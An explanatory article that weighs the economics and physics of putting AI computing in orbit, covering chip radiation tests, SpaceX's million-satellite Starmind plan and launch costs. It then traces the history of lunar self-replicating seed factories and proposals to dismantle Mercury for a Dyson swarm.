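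Radiation slowly wears out chips, and single particles can also corrupt a calculation. To test both effects, Google put one of its Trillium AI chips in a proton beam. A well-shielded chip in the planned orbit would absorb about 750 rad, a unit of radiation dose, in five years. The chip's memory began to malfunction at 2,000 rad, and radiation caused no permanent failure at doses up to 15,000 rad.

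Corrupted calculations are a more serious problem. The chip made an undetected error about once for every 17 rad of radiation, or about nine times a year in orbit. If it answered one request a second, about one answer in three million would be affected, which the researchers think is probably acceptable. But 100,000 chips training a model would make about 100 such errors an hour, and an error in one chip can spread to the whole model. The researchers say the effect on training needs further study.

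On Earth, technicians can replace failed chips, but in orbit the easiest solution is to launch spares from the start. If 5% of the working chips failed each year, 77% would be left after five years, and an operator would need to launch about 13% more chips to get the same average amount of computing as if none had failed. A satellite lasts about five years, and its solar panels and radiators are lost with it. The owner of a data centre on the ground could put new chips in the same building and use the same solar panels for 25 years.

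### What has flown

Google and the satellite company Planet launched the first Suncatcher prototype on 1 October 2026. It carries four of Google's chips, but its solar panels supply at most 1 kW, enough to run one chip for about 20 minutes at a time, according to ETV Bharat's *Google's Space Satellite Runs AI In Orbit For The First Time* (2026). On 30 October Google announced that the satellite had answered its first prompt with a haiku. The company plans to launch two more satellites in 2027, with more power and with laser links that could let them share work.

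ETV Bharat calls this the first data-centre-class AI chip to operate in space, but ACS reports that a smaller company, Starcloud, had already run a Google model on an Nvidia H100 in orbit in 2025. These flights show that the chips can survive launch and work for short periods. They provide little evidence about cost or about cooling a large system, since Google's prototype has a millionth of the power of a one-gigawatt data centre.

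### SpaceX's million satellites

SpaceX wants to launch up to a million computing satellites in a network it calls Starmind. It applied in January 2026 to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, and the FCC gave conditional approval on 25 November. SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by November 2035 and all of them by November 2040, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026).

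The FCC has so far accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only for satellites below 600 km. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), filed with the FCC, describes a sample layout of 998,240 satellites, all between 686 and 1,002 km. Unless SpaceX changes that layout, it will need further approval before launching any of them. About 17,000 satellites operate in orbit today, and GAO warns that a large increase could cause collisions.

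Each Starmind satellite would supply its computers with 175 kW on average and up to 250 kW at peak, according to Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (2026), which cites the trade press. A million of them would average 175 GW, about three times what all the world's data centres drew in 2025. On 1 December Nvidia announced a compact rack of 72 AI chips designed with SpaceX for these satellites.

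In June, SpaceX told investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it could begin launching Starmind satellites as early as 2028. Elon Musk has since brought this forward to late 2027. The prospectus also warned that orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability", though Reuters notes that such warnings are legally required and protect the company from lawsuits. SpaceX also plans to spend more than $74 billion on two computing centres on the ground, in Texas and Arizona, according to Qazinform's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to one million satellites* (2026).

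### Launching one gigawatt

The number of flights for a gigawatt depends on how heavy the satellites are and how much each rocket carries:

flights = kilograms per kilowatt × 1,000,000 ÷ kilograms per flight

Google's estimates for the current Starlink satellite, 575 kg and 28 kW, give about 20 kg per kilowatt. This is optimistic for a computing satellite, which also has to carry servers and large radiators. The first Starlink model has a ratio of 37 kg per kilowatt, so 40 is a more cautious figure. The table also includes 10, in case engineers can halve the current ratio by combining panels, chips and radiators.

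SpaceX says its Falcon 9 rocket can carry about 23 tonnes to low orbit. Tunguz, an investor who analysed the prospectus, puts the figure for a fully reusable Starship, the Falcon 9's successor, at 100 tonnes. The Google researchers assume 200 tonnes for later versions of Starship.

| Satellite mass per kilowatt | Total for 1 GW | Falcon 9 flights | Starship flights at 100 tonnes | Starship flights at 200 tonnes |
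|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 10,000 tonnes | 430 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 kg | 20,000 tonnes | 870 | 200 | 100 |
| 40 kg | 40,000 tonnes | 1,740 | 400 | 200 |

SpaceX made a record 165 orbital launches in 2025, all with Falcon 9, according to Wall (2026) in *The heart of Starmind*. If each had carried 23 tonnes of computing satellites at 20 kg per kilowatt, together they would have delivered about 0.19 GW.

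Starship has only begun to carry satellites. Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026) reports that it put 26 new Starlinks into orbit on 28 September 2026 and another 26 on 13 November. Starship can hold up to 60. An engine shutdown cut the September mission from ten hours to three. The two flights were 46 days apart, and at that rate, about eight a year, the 200 flights needed for a gigawatt would take 25 years even with full loads.

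Musk's target is 30 Starship launches a day by 2030, or nearly 11,000 a year. Carrying 100 tonnes each, these flights could lift 55 GW of satellites a year at 20 kg per kilowatt. But to reach that target, SpaceX would have to double its launch rate about every five months until the end of 2030. Some of the flights would also have to carry Starlink satellites. Launching the 100,000 new ones planned would take about 1,700 flights, and because each satellite lasts about five years, replacing them would take about 340 flights a year.

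The atmosphere may also limit growth on this scale. If a million satellites of 3.5 tonnes each (175 kW at 20 kg per kilowatt) were replaced every five years, 700,000 tonnes of hardware would be retired a year. Much of it would probably burn up during re-entry. SpaceX has promised to deploy the network in phases and measure the effects.

### What orbit would cost

Musk said in 2026 that space would be the cheapest place to train AI within two years, "maybe three at the latest", according to Formosa Deportiva's *SpaceX launches Google AI chips into orbit*. The Google researchers are more cautious. They think launch prices could fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. At that price, they calculate, launching a satellite like today's Starlink would cost $810 a year per kilowatt over its five-year life, compared with $14,700 at the present Falcon 9 price of $3,600 per kilogram. American data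 centres pay $570 to $3,000 a year per kilowatt for electricity.

Google's forecast of $200 per kilogram assumes that the launch price falls by about 20% each time the total mass SpaceX has launched doubles. It starts from Falcon Heavy's price of $1,800 per kilogram, when SpaceX had launched 400 tonnes in total. Launching another 370,000 tonnes would double that total almost ten times and lower the price to about $200 (1,800 × 0.8^9.9). That would take about 1,800 Starship flights carrying 200 tonnes each, or 180 a year for ten years.

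Prices have not followed that curve recently. The 11,000 or so Starlinks now in orbit weigh nearly 3,000 tonnes even if all are the lightest model, so on that curve the price should be about $900 a kilogram by now. But SpaceX's costs may have fallen that far. The researchers cite estimates that its profit margin is as high as 75%, in which case a kilogram it charges $3,600 to launch would cost it $900. SpaceX can launch its own satellites at cost, while Google has to pay the market price, which competition could lower.

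Independent reviewers have not published a full cost estimate to compare with these claims. GAO calls the economics a challenge but gives no figures. Rick Ward, whose company OrbitsEdge makes small computers for satellites, told Saxena's trade-fair audience that computing in orbit now costs far more than on the ground. The consultancy Futurum agrees in *SpaceX S-1*, but thinks SpaceX could gain a large advantage if Starship brought launch costs below $100 per kilogram.

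These views differ mainly because of their assumed launch prices. A drop from $3,600 to $100 per kilogram reduces the launch bill 36-fold, while the satellite masses in the table differ only fourfold. At 20 kg per kilowatt, launching a gigawatt would cost $72 billion at the present price, more than three times as much as the chips. It would cost $4 billion at $200 per kilogram and $2 billion at $100.

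Cheap launches might still not be enough, because Google's comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellites. On the ground, a gigawatt's electricity and the wear on its building cost about $7 billion over five years. To match that, an orbital operator that paid $4 billion for launch could spend $3 billion on 20,000 tonnes of satellites, excluding the chips, or $150 per kilogram. Satellites today cost far more than that, though a car costs perhaps $20 per kilogram. Halving the satellites' mass would also halve the launch cost, raising the allowance to $500 per kilogram, so lighter designs may matter as much as further cuts in launch prices.

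Companies might pay extra to put data centres in orbit rather than wait for a grid connection. If a gigawatt of chips would otherwise sit idle for two years, at a cost of $4 billion a year, using them sooner would be worth another $400 per kilogram of satellite. Orbit is therefore more attractive during a power shortage, but only if rockets are available. Musk's forecast looks unlikely because it requires launch prices to fall more than tenfold and satellite factories to become very cheap by 2029. The mid-2030s seem possible if Starship becomes fully reusable.

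### Rockets and chips

Data centres in orbit need no land or grid connection, but they have to wait for rockets, and at present that wait is longer than the wait for power on the ground. Even the 180 Starship flights a year that Google forecasts would carry less than 2 GW of satellites, while the chips made in 2026 can fill 30 to 40 GW of data centres. Rocket supply is also easily disrupted. A Vulcan rocket failed on 15 November 2026, destroying 40 Amazon satellites, and the Vulcan fleet could be out of service for months.

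Satellites don't relieve the chip shortage, and might make it worse because nobody can repair them. If Starmind's satellites lasted five years, replacing a fifth of them each year would take 35 GW of computing hardware, more than all the AI servers that could be built with chips made in 2026. SpaceX seems to expect this problem, and has started a chip-making project, Terafab, with a long-term goal of producing a terawatt of computing hardware a year.

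The case for orbit is stronger for an economy that has grown close to the Earth's limits on land and waste heat. A data centre in space can easily meet Zhu and Zhu's condition that it keep more heat off the Earth than its launch releases. A Starship burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane, which releases about 50 terajoules of heat. If it carries 100 tonnes of satellites that use 5 MW, they keep that much heat off the Earth in about four months.

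Mass would be a much harder problem. Supplying 20 TW in orbit, as much as the world now uses, would take 400 million tonnes of satellites at 20 kg per kilowatt. Launching them would take four million Starship flights every five years. An economy that large would have a strong reason to make the heaviest parts in space, perhaps from lunar material.

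## Starting an industry in space from a small seed

People could land 100 tonnes of machines on the Moon instead of launching 400 million tonnes of satellites. The machines would dig up lunar soil and turn it into more machines like themselves, reaching a total of about 420 million tonnes after 22 doublings. Rockets would carry only the first 100 tonnes, so launched mass would no longer limit growth.

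Engineers call such a starting set a seed factory. The Moon is the usual choice because its soil is rich in oxygen, silicon and metals, and because lifting a kilogram off it takes about a twentieth of the energy needed on Earth. The plan depends above all on closure, which is the fraction of the factory's own mass that it can make from local materials. At 90% closure, a tenth of the mass of every new machine must still come from Earth.

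### The first estimates

The physicist Gerard O'Neill, who wanted people to live in space colonies, at first expected to need about 3,000 tonnes of equipment from Earth. In 1978 he founded the Space Studies Institute, whose workshops over the next two years looked for the smallest factory that could process lunar material. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the workshops estimated that several kinds of partly self-replicating factory would have masses of 15 to 107 tonnes, with a doubling time of 90 days. O'Neill put the cost at well under $10 billion.

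A factory that doubles every 90 days has to make its own mass in about 130 days (90 / 0.69). That is at least three times as fast as Binder's estimate for automated industry on Earth. The workshop participants were this optimistic partly because they left the hardest jobs to people. Operators on Earth would control many of the machines by radio, and a human would go into space to do repairs. The participants thought replacing this repairman with a machine was beyond the technology of the time.

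In summer 1980, NASA sponsored a study at the University of Santa Clara of a factory that could work with nobody on site. NASA published the team's report as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), and Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe the design. Paving robots use focused sunlight to melt the soil into a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the floor and carry the soil to chemical plants, which use acid to separate out the useful elements. Other machines cast and cut these into parts, which robots assemble. A roof of solar cells supplies about 1.7 MW. The 100-tonne seed takes a year to unpack and then makes 100 tonnes of its own components a year.

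The team chose the 100-tonne seed mass and the one-year copying time as trial values and did not derive them from a full design. It picked 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have landed very roughly that much, and partly as a compromise after comparing the workshops' estimates with a 433-tonne seed from an earlier study of interstellar probes. The team then estimated the mass of each subsystem and found that the total was consistent with 100 tonnes. Freitas and Zachary call the design a proof of principle and its numbers crude, so it is weak evidence about how fast a real factory would grow.

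Freitas and Zachary forecast an output of a million tonnes after ten years and more than 4 billion after 18. These figures also assume that all the factories work together on each new one, so that with *N* factories, the next takes 1/*N* of a year. By the time there were 1,000 factories, they would have to finish another in under nine hours. If each factory instead built one copy of itself a year, there would be 512 factories after ten years, including the year of setting up, and they would make about 51,000 tonnes a year. After 18 years they would make about 13 million tonnes a year, roughly 1/300 of the published figure.

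### Elements and parts

Freitas and Zachary also worked out whether lunar soil contains the right elements. For each element, they calculated how many kilograms of soil a factory must process to make one kilogram of new factory:

R = O / (E × I)

O is the element's share of the factory's mass, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction the chemical plant recovers, assumed to be 93%. If an element makes up 1% of the factory but only 0.1% of the soil, R is 0.01 / (0.93 × 0.001), or about 11. The same soil can yield several elements, so the element with the highest R determines how much the robots must dig.

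A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kg of soil for each kilogram of new machinery. The lunar design uses only 18 elements and needs 45 kg. To make 100 tonnes of machinery a year, its robots would dig about 12 tonnes of soil a day, compared with about 800 for the American mix. With either mix, 2 to 14 kg of soil per kilogram of machinery is enough for 90% closure, and nearly all the extra digging is for the last 10%. Freitas and Zachary therefore suggest that it may be cheaper to import the last 5% to 10%, which engineers call "vitamin parts".

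Having the right elements is not enough to make a ball bearing or a computer chip, because each part requires tools, and the tools have parts of their own. If every part on the list of parts to make adds an average of 0.9 new parts, the final list is ten times as long as the original (1 / (1 − 0.9)). If it adds one or more, the list never ends. Industry on Earth as a whole makes all its own parts, but Freitas and Zachary say nobody knows how small such a system could be. Ellery (2016), in *Are self replicating machines feasible*, calls near-complete closure the most critical issue for self-replication.

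### Metzger's generations

*Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2013) avoids part of this problem by starting with machines that can't copy themselves. It assumes that each generation of equipment builds the next, and that the equipment becomes more capable over about 20 years. The table shows the plan, with each machine's weight given relative to its first-generation equivalent.

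| Generation | Weight of each machine | New abilities | Electronics from Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Makes gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics and solar cells | All, inside finished machines |
| 2 | 2.5 times | Makes the same materials, but more of them | All, as sealed boxes |
| 2.5 | 2.5 times | Adds plastics, rubber and simple electrical components | Nearly all |
| 3 | 1.5 times | Makes circuit boards and more chemicals | 10%, mainly chips |
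| 4 | 1 | Builds large equipment, including machines for making chips | 5% |
| 5 | 1 | Makes chips and robots | 1% |
| 6 | 1 | Makes everything it needs | None |

The first generation weighs 7.7 tonnes and consists of five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. Factories on Earth make all of it from good materials. People on Earth operate the robots, working in a simulation of the site to cope with the 2.5-second signal delay.

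The second generation of machines is cruder than the first because the first can't make materials as good as those it is made of. High launch costs keep the first set small, so it has only a simple refinery, which produces what Metzger and colleagues call "mongrel alloys". These alloys are weak, so parts made from them have to be thicker, which makes the second-generation machines 2.5 times as heavy and slower to print. If each printer makes 0.5 kg an hour and has power 70% of the time, eight printers make 24.5 tonnes a year. A second-generation set weighs about 19 tonnes, so printing one takes a little over nine months.

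Generation 2.5 works alongside generation 2 and is no better built. It widens the range of materials because later machines need seals, insulation and solvents. Metzger and colleagues compare the early equipment to the machines of the 1700s. The lunar industry would improve this equipment until it reached modern standards. They expect this to happen much faster than it did on Earth because engineers already know how to build the later machines.

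The result depends heavily on how fast the equipment works. At half speed, the industry needs a total of 12 tonnes landed from Earth and grows to 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. At full speed, it grows to as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots, but it needs 41 tonnes from Earth, because a faster-growing industry needs more robots and electronics before it can make its own.

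| Estimate | Landed from Earth | Share made on the Moon | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Studies Institute, 1978–80 | 15–107 tonnes | Most of the mass, but not the complex parts | Doubles every 90 days |
| NASA summer study, 1980 | 100 tonnes | 90–95%, or all of it with much more digging | Copies itself in a year |
| Metzger, half speed | 12 tonnes | Rises to 100% | 156 tonnes after about 20 years |
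| Metzger, full speed | 41 tonnes | Rises to 100% | Up to 40,000 tonnes by generation 6 |

### The last few per cent

Earth must supply (1 − closure) × the mass of the industry, where closure is the fraction of that mass made in space. Early studies of making things in space from lunar material found closure of up to 96%. At that level, 40,000 tonnes of industry would need 4%, or 1,600 tonnes, from Earth. Most of that would be chips, other electronics and precision parts. The share is similar in Metzger's first set of equipment, where electronics make up 390 kg of 7.7 tonnes, or 5%.

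For every tonne that lands near the Moon's poles, rockets must lift about four into low Earth orbit. Delivering the 1,600 tonnes would therefore take 64 Starship flights carrying 100 tonnes each, a large but not impossible programme. But each time the industry doubled, its total imports would double too, reaching 1.6 million tonnes after ten more doublings.

With incomplete closure, growth changes from exponential to linear once all available rockets are in use. If 100 Starship flights a year landed 2,500 tonnes of parts, an industry with 96% closure could add 62,500 tonnes of equipment a year (2,500 / 0.04), however large it had already become. At 99.9% closure it could add 2.5 million tonnes a year, as much as it could at 96% closure with 40 times as many flights.

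Chips would probably be the last thing worth making on the Moon, because they weigh so little. If bare chips were 1% of the electronics' mass, which is only a guess, an industry that imported only chips would have 99.95% closure. But Metzger and colleagues find that within a few decades even chips would become too expensive to launch. They plan to build dust-free laboratories on the Moon and make chips there that are less dense than those from Earth.

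Building chip-making machines on the Moon is the least convincing step in the plan. Metzger and colleagues expect that after another couple of decades of progress, robots will do this as easily as people do on Earth. But it is hard on Earth, even with thousands of suppliers nearby, and only ASML can make the most advanced machines. Older kinds of chip are simpler and might be good enough to control an excavator. AI running on the Moon would need better chips, though operators could instead run it on Earth and accept the communication delay.

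Designing machines that need less also raises closure. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that closure favours simple designs over sophisticated ones, and that adding asteroid material to lunar material would allow full physical closure. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) proposes sending the seed to an asteroid on a single rocket, where it would build thousands of spider-like robots and their tools. Controlling robots from Earth would be much harder there than on the Moon, because signals take minutes rather than seconds.

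### What sets the pace

The doubling time of a seed factory is roughly its mass divided by how fast it makes parts. Metzger and colleagues assume in their main results that each printer makes 0.5 kg an hour, but the metal and plastic printers on sale when they wrote made 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At 0.1 kg an hour, the eight printers would make 4.9 tonnes a year in total and would take almost four years, instead of nine months, to make the second-generation set. With printers this slow, they say, each generation might have to work for ten years, while its machines wore out and its operators' wages added up.

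Adding printers helps only up to a point, because the factory must also reproduce the printers. A 300 kg printer that makes 0.1 kg an hour and runs 70% of the time needs about six months to print its own weight. The paper gives about three months, which doesn't match its own figures. If the copy is 2.5 times as heavy, it takes 15 months, and the factory can't double faster than that however many printers it has. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting the parts in aluminium or iron, which they expect to reach 1 kg an hour. That seems reasonable, since foundries on Earth already work this way.

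Sunlight matters almost as much. Peaks near the lunar poles might have solar power 70% of the time, but sites nearer the equator would have it only 40% of the time. That difference cuts each generation's output by a factor of 1.75, which compounds to a factor of 16 over five steps (1.75^5). If robots took three times as long to assemble each machine, Earth would have to land 83 tonnes instead of 41, or the project would take another six to eight years.

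Metzger and colleagues assume that after the fifth generation the industry's energy use triples every year, doubling in under eight months. At that rate, it would exceed the energy use of the United States within 11 years of that generation. Their only basis for the rate is an extrapolation from their own model, which leaves out the cost of developing the technology. It is hard to see why a lunar industry should grow faster than a fully automated one on Earth. It would have free land and no neighbours to object, but it would also have abrasive dust, two-week nights at most sites and no nearby supplier of spare parts.

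### Tests and missed dates

The tests that Metzger and colleagues cite cover only a few steps of the first generation. Engineers field-tested machines for digging and paving. In 2008 and 2010, they tested equipment for extracting oxygen from soil on Mauna Kea, a volcano in Hawaii. One method heats the mineral ilmenite, an oxide of iron and titanium, with hydrogen, which combines with some of the oxygen to form water and leaves metallic iron behind. An electric current then splits the water into oxygen, which is stored, and hydrogen, which is reused. Ellery describes a 72 kg package called RESOLVE, designed to do this at the Moon's south pole and to look for ice.

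At one point, oxygen plants were the only chemical plants for lunar soil that NASA had developed and field-tested. The best-known demonstration on another world also made oxygen. MOXIE, on NASA's Perseverance rover, produced it from carbon dioxide in the Martian air, according to Space Settlement Progress' *An architecture for in situ production of bioplastics to build habitats*. Oxygen would be valuable as rocket propellant, and the iron left over from ilmenite could also be useful. But these tests didn't turn soil into machine parts, which a seed factory has to do thousands of times with little help.

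The early timetables were not met. In 1990 O'Neill thought that pilot plants could be running on the Moon and in space by 2000, and that a system processing 100,000 tonnes of lunar material a year could follow by 2002–05. The NASA team wanted its factory to start work early in the twenty-first century. Lunar missions still bring everything they use from Earth, according to Space Settlement Progress' *A vision for industry on the Moon*. The Space Studies Institute approved a project on self-replicating systems in 1996, but by 2003 it had found no research proposal that met its funding criteria.

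Money and interest ran out before anyone built a seed to test the doubling times, so these failures don't show that the times were wrong. Morris (2016) reports in *Yes, We Can Build Industry in Space* that a plan Metzger published in 2016 would have cost 3% to 12% of NASA's annual budget for three decades. Metzger said the main obstacle was convincing people that the idea was realistic. That claim is hard to accept while closure and robot repair remain unsolved.

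AI has also developed in a different order from the one Metzger's team expected. The 2013 paper follows the roboticist Hans Moravec's forecast that robots would match lizards by 2020, mice by 2030, monkeys by 2040 and people by 2050. AI systems learned to write software and prove theorems while robots still had trouble handling ordinary objects. AI may therefore be able to do the planning and supervision in Metzger's scheme well before robots can do the physical work.

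### Dismantling Mercury

The largest version of the idea uses a whole planet as raw material. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) examines whether a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach. The probes would need a great deal of energy, so the paper assumes that machines would turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm, a set of mirrors and power converters surrounding the sun.

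The project feeds itself. Solar collectors power machines that launch rock from Mercury, factories turn the rock into more collectors, and these send power back to launch more rock. Armstrong and Sandberg make five assumptions:

1. A third of the sunlight that hits the collectors reaches Mercury as useful power.
2. The first collectors cover one square kilometre of the planet's surface.
3. A tenth of the power goes into launching material, and the rest into processing it or into losses.
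4. Turning the material into collectors and moving them into orbit takes five years.
5. Half of the planet's material is suitable.

"Eternity in Six Hours" estimates that Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of it removed in the last four years. A rough calculation shows why. Sunlight at Mercury delivers about 9,200 watts per square metre, so at about one-third efficiency a square kilometre of collectors supplies 3 GW, of which 300 MW goes into launching. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes 9 megajoules, so the launchers can send up about 5 million tonnes in five years. Half of that makes 680 square kilometres of new collectors at 3.9 kg per square metre. If each five-year cycle multiplies the area 680-fold, six cycles, or 30 years, are enough to surround the sun.

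The timetable depends mostly on the five-year step. If that step took one year, the total would be about eight years by the same rough calculation. Starting with 100 square kilometres of collectors instead of one would save less than one cycle. Armstrong and Sandberg similarly say that the details don't matter much as long as the feedback works.

But the calculation tracks energy and assumes that there are always enough launchers, refineries and factories to use it. If half of Mercury's mass left in the final four years, machines would have to launch more than 17 kg a second from every square metre of the planet's surface. No known machinery could dig up and launch rock that fast, even with unlimited power.

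Heat is another obstacle. The blogger thequantummilkman points out in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that turning all the sun's power into heat on Mercury would raise its surface to about 97,000 K. The launchers would melt far below that temperature, so the power has to stay low enough for the planet to radiate away the waste heat. The table follows the blogger's method, which assumes that half the power lifts rock and half becomes heat.

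| Highest surface temperature | What happens there | Years to supply the lifting energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | Rock stays solid | 14,000 |
| 2,000 K | Rock and iron melt | 850 |
| 3,000 K | Rock and iron boil | 170 |
| 4,000 K | The most heat-resistant known materials melt | 50 |

If only a tenth of the power goes into launching, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, the times could be up to nine times longer. So 31 years looks far too short for dismantling all of Mercury, but a Dyson swarm might not need the whole planet. They suggest mirrors of very thin film, and if the collectors weighed a hundredth as much, 1% of Mercury would be enough. Lifting that much takes 1.7% of the energy needed to dismantle the whole planet, which the launchers could supply in about 14 years at 2,000 K. Mining asteroids would also help, since heat escapes more easily from many small bodies than from one large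 one.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* cites the paper as a striking example of exploratory engineering, the study of what known physics would allow. Armstrong and Sandberg say that working this out is easier than predicting when anyone could do it. They assume only that AI and self-replicating machines will become available within the next few millennia, and that people can automate any task they can perform. To support the second assumption, they cite NASA's 1980 lunar factory design, which was itself only a proof of principle. The 31 years start when such machines already work.

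### What must exist on Earth first

At current prices, landing a seed on the Moon would cost much more than launching it. Landing a 100-tonne seed requires about 400 tonnes in low Earth orbit, or four full Starships. Launching that much at the present Falcon 9 price would cost $1.4 billion, a small fraction of the price of a one-gigawatt data centre, but this excludes the landers. Space Settlement Progress puts the current cost of delivery to the lunar surface at about $1 million a kilogram, or $100 billion for the whole seed, so a large, reusable lander would have to be developed first.

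The seed would also need robots that can assemble and repair one another. People could steer the first few by radio, but running 100,000 robots around the clock would take about 420,000 operators working in shifts. AI could replace those operators if it could handle unexpected events, but today's robots would still need human mechanics.

Engineers would then have to show that a small group of machines can make nearly all of its own parts from a short list of materials. Freitas and Zachary describe a Japanese plant, due to open in 1980, where robots would make other robots with a staff of only 100. A plant like that automates assembly but still relies on outside suppliers for metal, motors and chips. A seed factory has to do those suppliers' work itself, on a small scale. The obvious place to test one is a desert on Earth, where people can reach it to make repairs.

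The owners of a working seed factory would have good reason to build more of them on Earth, where customers and spare parts are close, so the first large self-expanding industry will probably be here. The estimates of 12 to 107 tonnes for a lunar seed come from people trying to save on launches. If industry on Earth had already become rich and automated, it could instead land 10,000 tonnes on the Moon with about 400 Starship flights. Compared with a 100-tonne seed, that would save between six and seven doublings. It would also leave room for steelworks and machine tools, so the second generation of equipment need not be cruder than the first.
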